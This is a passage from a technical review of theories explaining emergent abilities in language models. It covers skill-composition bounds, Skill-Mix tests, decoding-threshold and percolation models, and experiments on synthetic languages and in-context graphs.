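Arora and Goyal plot the limits as performance curves. One point they read from the curves is (0.8, 0.16), which means that at least 80% of skills have errors on no more than 16% of their texts. With eight skills per text and errors on 5% of texts, the inequality gives almost exactly this point, since at α = 0.2 it holds once β exceeds about 3.3, and 3.3 × 0.05 is 0.165.

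The theorem's guarantee is only modestly stronger than what simple counting gives. Counting shows that at most 30% of skills can have error rates more than 3.3 times the average, and the theorem lowers this to 20%, or to 12% with 16 skills per text. Arora and Goyal conclude that, at the same loss, models should learn skills more effectively from complex text than from simple text, though they knew of no study that had measured this.

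### Pairs after one step, sets of four after two

The theorem has a corollary about sets of skills. Suppose scaling halves the excess loss, so that the share of texts with errors falls from θ to θ/2. If we then join the texts at random in twos, a joined text contains an error if either half does, so at most a share θ of joined texts contain one. Each joined text requires 2k skills, which form k random pairs. If we treat each pair as a single skill, k and θ are the same as before scaling, so the theorem gives the same guarantee for pairs as it did for single skills. Another halving gives the same guarantee for sets of four.

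The table shows this over repeated tenfold increases in both parameters and data. The last column applies the product law from the previous section to a task with 16 independent subskills, each starting at a 10% error rate.

| Tenfold increases | Excess loss | Set size that reaches the original single-skill level | Success on 16 subskills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 44% |
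| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 82% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 90% |

The two calculations agree because errors are small. If each skill fails with probability ε, halving ε gives pairs a success rate of (1 − ε/2)², or 1 − ε + ε²/4, which is nearly the original single-skill rate of 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, pairs reach 90.25%, compared with the original 90% for single skills. At ε = 0.8, the difference is larger, with the product law giving 36% for pairs compared with the original 20%.

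The percentages in the table rise gradually. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row requires a hundred times as much compute as the one above, and going from 19% to 90% takes 100 million times as much. Arora and Goyal say that "slow emergence" better describes how most abilities improve, and their theory describes a crossover with model size and data as the control variables.

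They find the number of combinations remarkable. In their example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of 10,000 single skills. Training on a thousand times more data should make it equally good at most sets of eight skills. There are around 10³² such sets if order counts, so the model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in 10 trillion tokens.

However, the corollary does not guarantee that a model can use two skills on the same problem. The two skills in a pair may come from unrelated texts that the proof has placed side by side, and the model succeeds by understanding both texts. The definition of competence also makes the average over pairs equal the average over single skills in any model, because each text counts once for every skill it requires and once for every pair.

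The assumption about cloze questions is another weak point. To support it, Arora and Goyal prove that if the excess loss at some word is ε, there is a two-option question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But this question asks which of two lists contains the next word, which hardly tests comprehension. The bound also falls too slowly for the theory. An excess of 0.02 allows an error rate of 20%, and the excess must fall to 0.005, a quarter as much, to lower that to 10%. If real errors followed the square root, pairs would need two tenfold steps instead of one.

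Arora and Goyal acknowledge other limits. Their guarantees cover only texts like those in the training distribution. Real text also comes in clusters, such as mathematics or news, and how much the loss fell within each cluster can't be inferred from a fall in the overall loss.

### Tests on new combinations

In *Skill-Mix*, the main experiment inspired by the theory, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) collected 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, they picked some skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short passage that showed all the skills. If they asked for k skills, the passage could have at most k − 1 sentences. A second model graded it.

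The table gives the share of skill combinations for which the best of three passages earned full marks, with GPT-4 as grader. The last row takes the average share of requested skills that GPT-4 showed and raises it to the power k, as the product law would.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
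| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| Product law for GPT-4 | 92% | 68% | 60% | 47% | 35% |

The product law's predictions are close for two and three skills but too high for more than three. The comparison is rough because a passage that breaks another rule, such as the length limit, counts as zero in the average share.

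Larger LLaMA-2 models generally did better, as the theory predicts, but the results don't test its prediction of one doubling for each tenfold increase in scale. The LLaMA-2 models share a training set, so only the parameter count grew tenfold from the smallest to the largest. By the Chinchilla formula, that would cut excess loss by about 30%, well short of the half needed for a doubling. Yu and colleagues also didn't test single skills, which the corollary needs as a baseline. Size didn't reliably predict performance across developers either, since Falcon with 180 billion parameters did worse than Xwin-LM with 70 billion.

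Whether a model is judged able to combine three skills depends heavily on the grader. When LLaMA-2-70B graded its own passages, its score for three skills rose from 2% to 47%. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 to be the more accurate grader in spot checks, and human graders differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4.

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's correct passages used new combinations of skills and topics. They removed the 17 most common skills and withheld points when a passage named a skill outright. To estimate how many combinations a large corpus already contains, they multiplied upper estimates of how often a skill appears in a sentence of web text (1.44%, multiplied once for each skill), how often a topic appears (0.22%) and the number of sentences in the corpus (50 billion). By this estimate, the corpus contains at most 7% of the combinations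 of five skills and a topic, and 0.1% of those with six skills. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations it was tested on and 8% of the six-skill ones, so at least some of its correct passages must have used new combinations.

The result for six skills is much safer than the one for five. In later work, some of the same researchers put the chance of a five-skill combination appearing in two trillion tokens at 11%, barely below GPT-4's 12%. The estimate also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

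That later work gives the best evidence on whether combining skills is itself a skill. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on passages written by GPT-4. Training on passages with one skill each raised the model's score on single skills from 52% to 87%. But its score on pairs drawn from the literary and rhetorical skills fell from 17% to 15%, where the product law predicts about 76%. When they added passages with two skills, the score on pairs rose to 50%, while the score on single skills barely changed.

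The factor c from the previous section, which measures how well a model combines skills it already has, was about 0.2 after training on single skills and 0.65 after training on pairs. Part of the shortfall may come from the length limit, since a passage with two skills has to fit both into one sentence. On logic, reasoning and other skills outside those two categories, training on single skills raised performance on pairs from 28% to 43%, and Mistral-7B improved more than LLaMA-2. But c clearly isn't fixed at 1, the value one might hope for from Arora and Goyal's theory.

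The same experiment also found improvement beyond Arora and Goyal's guarantees, which cover only sets no larger than the number of skills in a training text. After training on passages with up to three skills, LLaMA-2-13B improved from 0% to 8% on sets of four literary and rhetorical skills. It also improved from 4% to 37% on sets of three skills that had appeared only one at a time in its fine-tuning texts. Zhao and colleagues describe this as learning a "meta-skill". The trend was the same when Claude 3 Opus did the grading, so any preference GPT-4 has for its own style doesn't explain it. However, each model was trained only once.

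More recent experiments conflict on whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught Llama-3.2-3B two logical skills from the *Skill-Mix* list as separate learned tokens, training each alongside other skills but never the two together. The model could then show both in one passage with high accuracy. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated that method on strings of digits and matched its accuracy when results for both orders of the two operations were pooled. When the orders were scored separately, accuracy was about 13% in one and between 44% and 90% in the other. A passage can show two skills in any order, so *Skill-Mix* may be the more forgiving test.

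One limitation of Arora and Goyal's graph is that its sets of skills have no internal structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and represented each solution as a tree whose branches are sub-problems. The models learned shallow trees that split the work evenly before deep, lopsided ones, and they stayed unreliable on right-leaning trees even when the depth was the same. So the number of skills a task requires doesn't determine when a model will learn it.

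### When a text teaches its last unknown skill

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) uses the same kind of graph but specifies how learning happens. Its simplest learner acquires a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill the text requires. It then recognises the new skill in every text that requires it.

In a small example with four skills, A to D, and four texts, the first text requires only A, the second A and B, the third B, C and D, and the fourth C and D. On its first pass through the texts, the learner picks up A. On the second it learns B, because B is now the only unknown skill in the second text. Then it stops, because both remaining texts contain two unknown skills. If we add one more text that requires B and C, the learner gets C from it and then D, so it ends up with four skills instead of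 two.

This procedure also decodes low-density parity-check codes, which protect messages against lost symbols. Each check in such a code covers several symbols, and if all but one arrive, the decoder can work out the missing one. Recovering that symbol may leave another check with only one missing, which the decoder can then work out, and so on. Decoding stalls when the share of missing symbols exceeds a sharp limit, and the skill graph has the same kind of limit.

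Let k now be the average number of skills per text, with the actual number varying at random (a Poisson distribution), and let R be the number of training texts per skill. Write q for the share of skills still unknown. The other skills in a text are all known with probability e^(−kq). A skill appears in kR texts on average, and it stays unknown only if none of them can teach it. This gives the recursion

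q(next) = exp(−kR · e^(−kq)),

which starts at q = 1 and runs until q stops changing. The share learned is 1 − q. The table shows where the recursion ends up just below and just above each threshold.

| Average skills per text | Threshold (texts per skill) | Share learned below | Share learned above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.04 | 34% at 1.0 | 93% at 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 22% at 1.4 | 99.7% at 1.5 |
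| 5 | 2.46 | 18% at 2.4 | nearly 100% at 2.5 |

This is a phase transition in the strict sense, because the curve becomes discontinuous in the limit of infinitely many skills. The control variable is the number of texts per skill. Success on whole texts rises even more steeply, because understanding a text requires all of its skills. With four skills per text, the learner understands about 4% of new texts at R = 1.4 and 99% at R = 1.5.

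A jump can occur only if k, the number of skills per text, is greater than e (about 2.72). This threshold comes from setting the slope of the recursion to 1 at its fixed point. When k is below it, many texts contain a single unknown skill from the beginning, and the share of skills learned rises smoothly with R. With more skills per text, hardly any texts start with just one unknown skill, so little is learned until a chain reaction begins.

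The chain reaction also appears over repeated passes through the same data. With four skills per text, the learner acquires about 10% of the skills in the first pass whether R is 1.4 or 1.5. Learning then slows in both cases. When R is 1.4, it stops at 22% of the skills. When R is 1.5, the learner has only a third of the skills after 20 passes and about half after 30, but 96% after 35.

Liao and colleagues extend the model by dividing skills into basic ones, learned in pretraining, and specialist ones, learned in fine-tuning. Each specialist skill requires three basic ones on average. With three skills per text, the share of specialist skills that can be learned rises from 14% with a pretraining set just below the threshold to 82% with one just above it. More fine-tuning data can't make up for missing basic skills. They also study several classes of skills, such as mathematics and law. If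 texts mix the classes, all of them cross their thresholds together, which would explain why several abilities sometimes jump at once.

They also ask whether the learned skills are connected. They link two learned skills if some training text requires both, and look for a giant component, a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of all skills. With five skills per text, this cluster appears at the same threshold as the skills themselves. With one skill per text on average, the learner gains skills smoothly but the cluster forms only at about 1.5 texts per skill, so skills and the associations between them can emerge at different points.

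### How much the threshold depends on the learner

The result depends mostly on the rule that a text with two unknown skills teaches nothing. Liao and colleagues also analyse a learner that can manage two unknowns at a time. Its threshold with four skills per text is about 0.5 texts per skill, a third of the original value. Real language models probably learn a little from texts with many unfamiliar elements, and nobody has worked out which of these learners they resemble, if any. The learner also goes through its texts repeatedly, while developers often show a language model each text only once or a few times. On a single pass, the original learner would learn nothing from any text it reached before it knew all but one of the text's skills.

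Real skills also differ enormously in how often they occur, but Liao and colleagues' basic model treats them all alike. If a tenth of the skills account for half of the links in the graph, the recursion with four skills per text no longer jumps, but rises steeply and smoothly as the learner acquires the common skills. With five skills per text, it still jumps. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) extends the decoding argument to concepts with a Zipf distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. The criterion for learning everything is the same as in the uniform case: the recursion must have no fixed point above zero where decoding would stall.

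The theory also leaves out model size. It ties the jump to the number of texts per skill, so it could explain why an ability appears with more data, but not why a larger network succeeds where a smaller one fails on the same data.

### Concepts, prerequisites and plateaus

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, try to account for model size. They separate concepts, which a model learns from texts by the same decoding process, from skills, which it builds out of concepts. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. For a fixed compute budget, a small model has more than enough text to learn its few concepts, while a very large one has too little text to learn its many. Nayak and Varshney prove that the best compromise is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, the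 rule DeepMind had found by experiment with Chinchilla.

Their match to Chinchilla's actual size is less impressive. It uses 200,000 parameters per concept, six concepts per text and 800,000 tokens per text. That makes each text as long as several novels, whereas Arora and Goyal had in mind texts of a paragraph to a few pages.

Under the equal-proportion rule, parameters and data grow together, so the number of texts per concept stays constant. With the values above, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, has five texts per concept, slightly above the decoding threshold of about 4.5 for six concepts per text. Larger models built by the same rule would also have five, so growth in model size would not take them across the threshold, and the jump in capability as models grow must have another cause.

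In Nayak and Varshney's model, the sharp transition comes from links between skills. The number of skills is fixed, and skills form levels from basic to advanced. A language model acquires an advanced skill if it has the skill's prerequisites on the level below and at least one concept associated with the skill. It can combine two skills directly if it has the prerequisites for both and enough pairs of their concepts have occurred together in its training texts. Nayak and Varshney also assume that if a language model can combine one skill with a second, and the second with a third, it can combine the first with the third.

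A task that needs m skills from one level therefore succeeds if all m belong to the giant component at that level. If S is the number of skills on a level and p is the chance that two of them are directly linked, the share γ of skills in the giant component satisfies γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ), and accuracy is at least γ^m. The share is zero until skills have an average of one link each, then reaches 80% at two links and 94% at three. Accuracy on a four-skill task is therefore at least 40% at two links per skill and 78% at three.

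By itself, γ rises continuously from zero, which produces a kink but no jump. But advanced skills can form links only when the levels below are already well connected, and p rises quickly as the language model learns more concepts. In Nayak and Varshney's calculations, accuracy on a task that draws on a single level looks like a step.

Most tasks draw on several levels, and their curves average many such steps. If the levels cluster around one value, the average rises smoothly. If they form separate groups, accuracy rises, plateaus and rises again as model size grows. Nayak and Varshney suggest that a plateau on a benchmark may be followed by another jump. But accuracy also plateaus when models have mastered everything in a benchmark except a few mislabelled questions, and the theory offers no way to distinguish the two cases from the accuracy curve alone.

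*When Skills Fail to Compose* gives evidence from digit operations against the assumption that the ability to combine skills carries over to new pairs. Combining two new operations almost always failed, even though both had been paired with some of the same familiar operations. Skills learned together in ordinary pretraining may combine more reliably, but the assumption still needs to be tested directly.

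No one has directly tested the threshold results on a trained language model. Liao and colleagues checked their formulas for the giant component against simulated graphs with 20,000 nodes, which disagreed somewhat with the theory for texts with one or two skills. Nayak and Varshney compared their scaling rule with published results, but they calculated their accuracy curves rather than measuring them. Experimenters have tested Arora and Goyal's prediction about combinations of skills, but not the rate it predicts or the cloze assumption behind it.

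### What a small model should already show

In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence at single skills is the precursor of competence at pairs. A developer could test a family of models on sets of one, two, four and eight skills and plot the scores against excess loss. If the theory is right, each time the number of skills doubles, the same score should occur at half the excess loss, so the single-skill scores of small models would forecast how bigger models score on larger sets. Making this forecast requires an estimate of excess loss, which nobody can compute from text alone because it depends on how unpredictable human writers are. Researchers usually estimate that unpredictability with the constant in a fitted scaling law. The results of Zhao and colleagues are a reason to measure c on pairs first.

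Liao and colleagues' model predicts a much weaker warning. Well below the threshold, most skills are missing, and tests of whole texts show almost no ability. But the share of skills learned becomes more sensitive to extra data closer to the threshold. With four skills per text, an increase from 1.3 to 1.4 texts per skill raises the share learned from 17% to 22%, and a further increase to 1.46 raises it to 27%. At 1.47, the share is 99.7%. A developer could look for this pattern by training several small models on slightly different amounts of data and checking whether equal additions of data produce growing gains. However, the developer couldn't use those gains to locate the threshold without some way to count the skills and the texts that require them.

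In Nayak and Varshney's model, the precursors are mastery of the prerequisites and a growing number of links between skills. Ordinary tests can measure mastery of the prerequisites but would rarely detect the links. If a level has 1,000 skills and one link per skill, only about one pair in a thousand is directly linked. A tester who tried 500 random pairs on a model just below the threshold would probably find at most one that worked because of such a link. Counting how often skills occur together in the training data would be more informative, if someone could first label the skills.

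## Percolation from scattered examples to a general rule

Nayak and Varshney's model involves links between skills, which are very hard to count. Lubana and colleagues apply similar mathematics to pairs of words that appear together in a model's training data, which are easier to count. If the data includes "hungry man", "tall man" and "hungry lawyer", that is some evidence that "tall lawyer" is also acceptable, even if it never appears. At first such inferences are few and isolated. The theory gives the amount of data at which they start to cover a whole category.

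### How a giant component forms

A random network can be built by starting with a million unlinked nodes and adding links one at a time between nodes picked at random. The early links mostly form pairs, and later ones join the pairs into small clusters. A search can measure a cluster by starting at one node, following its links to its neighbours, then following theirs. If nodes have fewer than one link each on average, each round reaches fewer new nodes than the last, and the search soon ends. Above an average of one link per node, each round can reach more than the last, and the search may continue until it has covered a fixed share of the network, called the giant component. The percolation threshold for a million nodes is 500,000 links, since each link has two ends.

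The giant component holds about 2% of the nodes at 1.01 links per node and 18% at 1.1, so its growth has a kink but no jump, unlike the decoding threshold in Liao and colleagues' skill graph. (The published version of Lubana and colleagues' definition of emergence asks for discontinuous improvement, which percolation doesn't produce. Their earlier wording, nonlinear improvement, fits better.)

At the threshold, the largest cluster in a random network of n nodes has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes. That is 1% of a million nodes but more than 20% of 90, so the kink is much more blurred in the smaller network.

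### Chains from seen pairs to unseen ones

Lubana and colleagues' network has two sets of nodes, entities (such as man, lawyer and telephone) and properties (such as walk, stoic and ring). A link means that the training text pairs the entity with the property. Suppose the text includes men walking, stoic men, lawyers walking and telephones ringing. It never describes a lawyer as stoic, but a chain of three links connects lawyer to stoic through walk and man. No chain connects lawyer to ring. On this account, the model should accept "stoic" as a property of lawyers and reject "ring".

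Let D be a matrix with a row for each entity, a column for each property, and a 1 for each pair that appears in the text. The matrix (DDᵀ)ⁿD has a positive entry wherever a chain of at most 2n + 1 links joins an entity to a property. The entry for the stoic lawyer is already positive at n = 1, while the entry for the ringing lawyer is zero for every n.

To find the threshold, let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the chance that the text has shown any given pair. An entity has about pK links, and each of those properties leads to about pE other entities. One round trip from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities by p²EK. The giant component appears when this factor passes 1, so the threshold is

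p = 1/√(EK).

The text has to show about √(EK) of the EK possible pairs. One class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so it has 162,000 possible pairs. The threshold is about 400 of these, or 0.25%.

The table applies the same theory to a very large class with 20 properties per entity. The last column gives the share of all entity-property pairs in which both members belong to the giant component and are therefore connected by some chain.

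| Pairs seen (class of 162,000) | Entities in the giant component | Properties in the giant component | Pairs joined by a chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 440 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 600 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 800 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,200 | nearly 100% | 49% | 49% |

A learner that could follow every chain would need only 800 pairs, half a percent of the total, to infer a third of the class. After that, its main limit is the properties it has not seen. At 800 pairs, 64% of the properties have not appeared, and nearly all the rest belong to the giant component.

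The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that all entities and all properties are about equally common. If a few are much more common than the rest, the threshold is lower and the giant component can grow more gradually at first. Lubana and colleagues cite a result for networks in which the share of nodes with k links falls as k^(−γ), with γ between 3 and 4. In these networks, the giant component grows as the excess over the threshold raised to the power 1/(γ − 3). At γ = 3.5 it grows as the square of the excess, so the growth curve no longer has a kink at the threshold.

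The other assumption is that classes don't share properties. In English, both people and buildings can be tall, so a learner that trusted every chain of links would wrongly infer that lawyers can have chimneys. A more careful learner would look for unusually densely linked groups of nodes. The first version of Lubana and colleagues' paper notes that the threshold for detecting such groups scales in the same way as the percolation threshold. Evidence for the scaling therefore can't distinguish a network that follows chains from one that detects groups.

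### Three phases in an artificial language

To test the theory, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language with exact rules. A grammar produces a pattern, such as adjective, subject, verb, object, and a program fills it with invented tokens like "subj5" and "descriptor1496". The standard version has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes that don't overlap. Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb, and descriptive constraints determine which descriptors can apply to an entity. Each entity is paired with a random 15% of its class's properties, so only about 24,300 of the 162,000 pairs in a class can occur in training.

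They trained a small Transformer, with two blocks of two attention heads each, for up to 100,000 steps. Each step used 128 new sentences, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. In 80% of the training examples, the task was to produce any valid sentence (free generation). In another 10% it was to put shuffled words in the right order (unscrambling), and in the remaining 10% it was to produce a sentence containing given words (conditional generation). The results are averages over three seeds.

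The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At the same time, it began to place more tokens correctly when unscrambling, but it still did poorly on both of the narrower tasks.

At around 1,000 steps, the model's accuracy on relative constraints went from almost zero to perfect, and the loss dropped suddenly on every task. Unscrambling and conditional generation improved shortly afterwards, mainly on sentences that require no knowledge of descriptors. Accuracy on descriptive constraints stayed just above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

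In the third phase, descriptive accuracy began to climb roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and reached 30% to 35%. Losses on the other two tasks fell slightly after a short delay.

Lubana and colleagues argue that memorised pairs can't account for this last climb. By their formula, a model that only memorises scores 10% from guessing plus the share of pairs it has memorised. If it must see a pair about four times to memorise it, it would score about 15% at 10,000 steps, and they put the limit at 20%. Even a model that had memorised every pair in the training language would score only 25% under this formula.

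That argument relies on a formula that treats each tested pair as a random choice from the class, but in free generation the model produces the pairs itself. A model that wrote only about pairs it had memorized would pass every descriptive check without inferring anything. Training even favours this, because 85% of the pairs in a class never occur. The probability-based measures don't rule this out, since they use sentences from the language itself, which contain only pairs that can occur in training. A more convincing test would take pairs that never occur and check whether the model gives a higher probability to those from the right class than to those from the wrong one.

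### Lining up the learning curves

Percolation also predicts that, with the number of entities fixed, the number of training steps before the transition should grow as √K. Lubana and colleagues tested 16 languages, varying K from 14,800 to 38,800 in increments of 1,600. The transition should take 1.6 times as many training steps for the largest K as for the smallest. They then plotted each learning curve against the number of training steps divided by √K. If the prediction is right, the transitions should line up on this axis.

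The results lined up for descriptive accuracy in free generation, and did so again when the experimenters doubled the number of entities to 1,800 or reduced the number of classes to two. Accuracy on relative constraints, which shouldn't depend on the number of descriptors, didn't shift. This is good evidence that the third phase depends on descriptive pairs in particular, and that its timing changes systematically with their number.

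The alignment of the curves is weaker evidence for the exponent of 0.5. The experimenters judged it by eye because they found it hard to define a transition point that a program could fit. They also allowed rescaling of the vertical axis, which is reasonable because accuracy isn't the same as cluster size. For the probability of a valid descriptor, exponents between 0.5 and 1 lined up the rescaled curves, and 0.5 looked best only without rescaling. Across this range of K, an exponent of 1 would delay the transition by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.6, which isn't a large difference to judge by eye.

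The absolute timing is a bigger problem. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so each step supplies around 32 descriptive pairs, or 3.2 per class. At that rate a class reaches its 400 pairs after about 130 steps, but the third phase starts between 1,000 and 7,000 steps, depending on the number of properties.

An obvious explanation is that one sighting isn't enough. If a link forms only after four sightings, as in the memorisation estimate, the predicted threshold in the standard language moves from far too early to about 7,300 steps, which is roughly right. But the exponent also rises from 0.5, the value Lubana and colleagues report, to about 0.85, because with twice as many properties any particular pair comes up half as often and repeats take longer to accumulate. These figures are calculated from the published settings, and an experiment could check them by recording how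 often each pair had occurred before the model accepted it.

### Unscrambling follows a different law

Unscrambling doesn't fit the theory. For sentences with descriptors, the accuracy curves line up when the number of steps is divided by K^1.5. This is the only case in which Lubana and colleagues could locate each transition with a fitted curve, and the fit gives an exponent of 1.4. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent for accuracy rose to about 2, while the exponent for descriptive accuracy in free generation stayed at 0.5. Other measures of unscrambling give different exponents from accuracy. Measures based on how highly the model ranks the correct descriptor line up at 0.5, and the log-probability of the whole sentence lines up at 2.

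The difference is large enough to matter in a forecast. From the smallest language to the largest, the transition comes 1.6 times later if the exponent is 0.5, 4.2 times later if it is 1.5, and 6.9 times later if it is 2. A developer who had used percolation to predict when unscrambling would appear would have expected it much too soon.

Lubana and colleagues don't explain the exponent. They suggest that the model also has to learn a circuit for unscrambling, and that how long this takes depends on the complexity of the language. Vocabulary may be part of the reason. The model can't put a descriptor in the right place until it has learned that the token is a descriptor, and the frequency of each descriptor falls in proportion to 1/K. That would contribute an exponent of 1, which is closer to the result but still too low.

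This shows that learning a structure and learning to use it can follow different laws. The percolation theory covers only learning the structure.

### One shared example is too little

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied inference along chains with much better control over the evidence for each link. Their main task takes three tokens and returns one. A hidden function combines the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and another combines that value with the third token. Both functions are random tables, so a network can't use an arithmetic shortcut. If two opening pairs give the same answer whenever they appear before the same third token, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. It can then infer the output for an unseen input if a chain of such swaps connects that input to a seen one.

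With 50 tokens and 5,000 training examples, a learner that accepts a swap after one shared context could reach every test input. But a GPT-2 model trained from scratch needed more data. At 10,000 examples, it learned inputs with many supporting contexts early and those with few late, if at all. Inputs that no chain could reach stayed at chance. When Chang and colleagues varied the size of the training set, accuracy rose sharply from failure to success near 20,000 examples, four times the minimum.

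They also proved that the required data should grow as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k), where n is the number of tokens and k is the number of shared contexts a swap needs. The exponent is 2 for one context, 2.25 for two and nearly 2.5 for many. The experiment measured an exponent of 2.26. Requiring more evidence per link therefore delays the transition and raises its exponent, as in the calculation for Lubana and colleagues' language.

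Some tasks never reach this kind of transition. In one variant, the middle token also feeds directly into the last function, so two openings with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they share that token. The network failed on this variant even when its training set contained nearly all possible combinations. It did reach 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal activity still had no common representation of the intermediate value. A researcher watching for that representation as a precursor would have missed the improvement.

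### Networks of algorithms, words in a prompt and fractal data

Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, applies percolation to a more abstract network, whose nodes are algorithms that a neural network could carry out, from memorising the training examples to applying a general rule. Training moves the neural network from one algorithm to another along the links. More data adds links, and more parameters add nodes, because a larger model can carry out algorithms that a smaller one can't. A new ability appears when an added node completes a route from poor algorithms to good ones. The theory therefore covers sudden jumps in ability as models grow, which Lubana and colleagues' theory leaves out.

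The same picture also predicts how grokking depends on the amount of data, D. Below a critical amount D_c, no route leads from memorisation to the general rule, and further training doesn't help. Above it, the time to generalise should be proportional to 1/(D − D_c), so a dataset 10% above the critical size should take ten times as long as one at twice the critical size. According to Gokhale, earlier theory and experiments on grokking agree with this relation.

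The part about model size is much harder to test. Gokhale ran no experiments, and nobody can list the algorithms available to a network or count the links between them. The argument also requires only one route to open, which can happen without a giant component. For now it offers a way to think about size and data together, but it can't predict the size at which an ability will appear.

Suggestive evidence comes from a pretrained language model, with prompt length as the control variable. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the words in the order of a random walk between neighbouring squares and measured the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. This probability rose slowly at first, then much faster beyond a certain prompt length,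 which was longer for larger grids. Copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt would have produced a different curve.

The model's internal vectors for neighbouring words also moved closer together, and they were closest shortly before accuracy began to rise sharply. Park and colleagues propose percolation as an explanation but call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small enough to blur any threshold, and they say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100. A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), found that models often can't flexibly use the structure they form this way, so an internal map of the grid is an unreliable sign of what the model can do with it.

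Other work from 2026 uses percolation to generate data. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, build datasets from clusters at the percolation threshold, where the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) and each cluster divides into smaller ones like itself. This structure is meant to imitate the nested categories of natural data while keeping the true categories known. They found that they could recover these categories from a trained network's activity with linear probes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) trained a Transformer on 16 × 16 grids in which a cluster of filled squares always connects the bottom to the top. Both studies fix the amount of percolation in their data, so neither tests whether a model crosses a threshold as it learns.

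### Growing clusters and short chains

If percolation is the right account, the clearest precursor is the growth of small clusters below the threshold. Let x be the number of pairs seen divided by the number at the threshold. In a large class, the cluster around an average entity contains 1/(1 − x²) entities, which is 1.3 at half the threshold, 2.8 at 80% and 5.3 at 90%. At these three points, chains lead to about 0.3, 1.8 and 4.3 unseen pairs for every pair the model has seen.

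A test on random pairs would miss nearly all of this. Even at 90% of the threshold, chains reach only about 1% of the pairs in the class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties. A tester with access to the training data could do much better by comparing unseen pairs that a short chain connects with unseen pairs from the same class that no chain connects. Before the threshold, the model should assign higher probability to the connected pairs, and this gap should fade as the giant component takes in the rest. Both groups come from the same class, so knowledge of the class alone couldn't produce the gap.

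Short chains should also work before long ones, since every extra link is another chance to fail. A network that can follow only short chains needs more data before those chains cover a class. A chain of 2n + 1 links passes through n other entities and n other properties, so the average number of such chains between an entity and a property is (EK)ⁿp^(2n+1). The table shows when this number reaches one for a class of 162,000 pairs.

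| Longest chain the model can follow | Pairs it must see | Exponent of EK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 link (memorisation) | 162,000 | 1 |
| 3 links | about 3,000 | 0.67 |
| 5 links | about 1,300 | 0.60 |
| 7 links | about 950 | 0.57 |
| No limit | about 400 | 0.50 |

Lubana and colleagues note that percolation describes inference exactly only if chains can be any length. If chain length has a fixed limit, there is no true critical point, and the transition becomes a crossover. A limit of three links would still allow a steep rise at around 1,000 steps in their standard language, and the exponent would be hard to distinguish from 0.5 in their plots.

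All these precursors are deductions from the theory. Lubana and colleagues measured neither cluster sizes nor success by chain length. Chang and colleagues come closest to a test. They found that inputs with more supporting contexts generalise first, but they sorted inputs by strength of evidence rather than chain length.

### Whether a small model should cross the threshold

The formula 1/√(EK) does not include the number of parameters. The percolation theory therefore implies that a small model trained on enough pairs should cross the same threshold as a large one, if it can store the links and follow the chains. Lubana and colleagues used a tiny Transformer in their experiment. Published jumps in capability with model size could still involve percolation if the larger models had also trained on more text, as they often have.

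Chang and colleagues offer some support. They trained GPT-2 models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exponent relating required data to the number of tokens, n, stayed the same. This suggests that the structure of the task determines how the requirement grows, although the threshold could still be several times higher for a small model at every n. On the variant that the smaller models failed, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not do significantly better.

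In Gokhale's version, by contrast, no amount of data will help if the small model can't carry out the algorithm that completes the route. In the other theory, limited depth could also hold the model back by restricting it to short chains, which would raise the number of pairs it needs.

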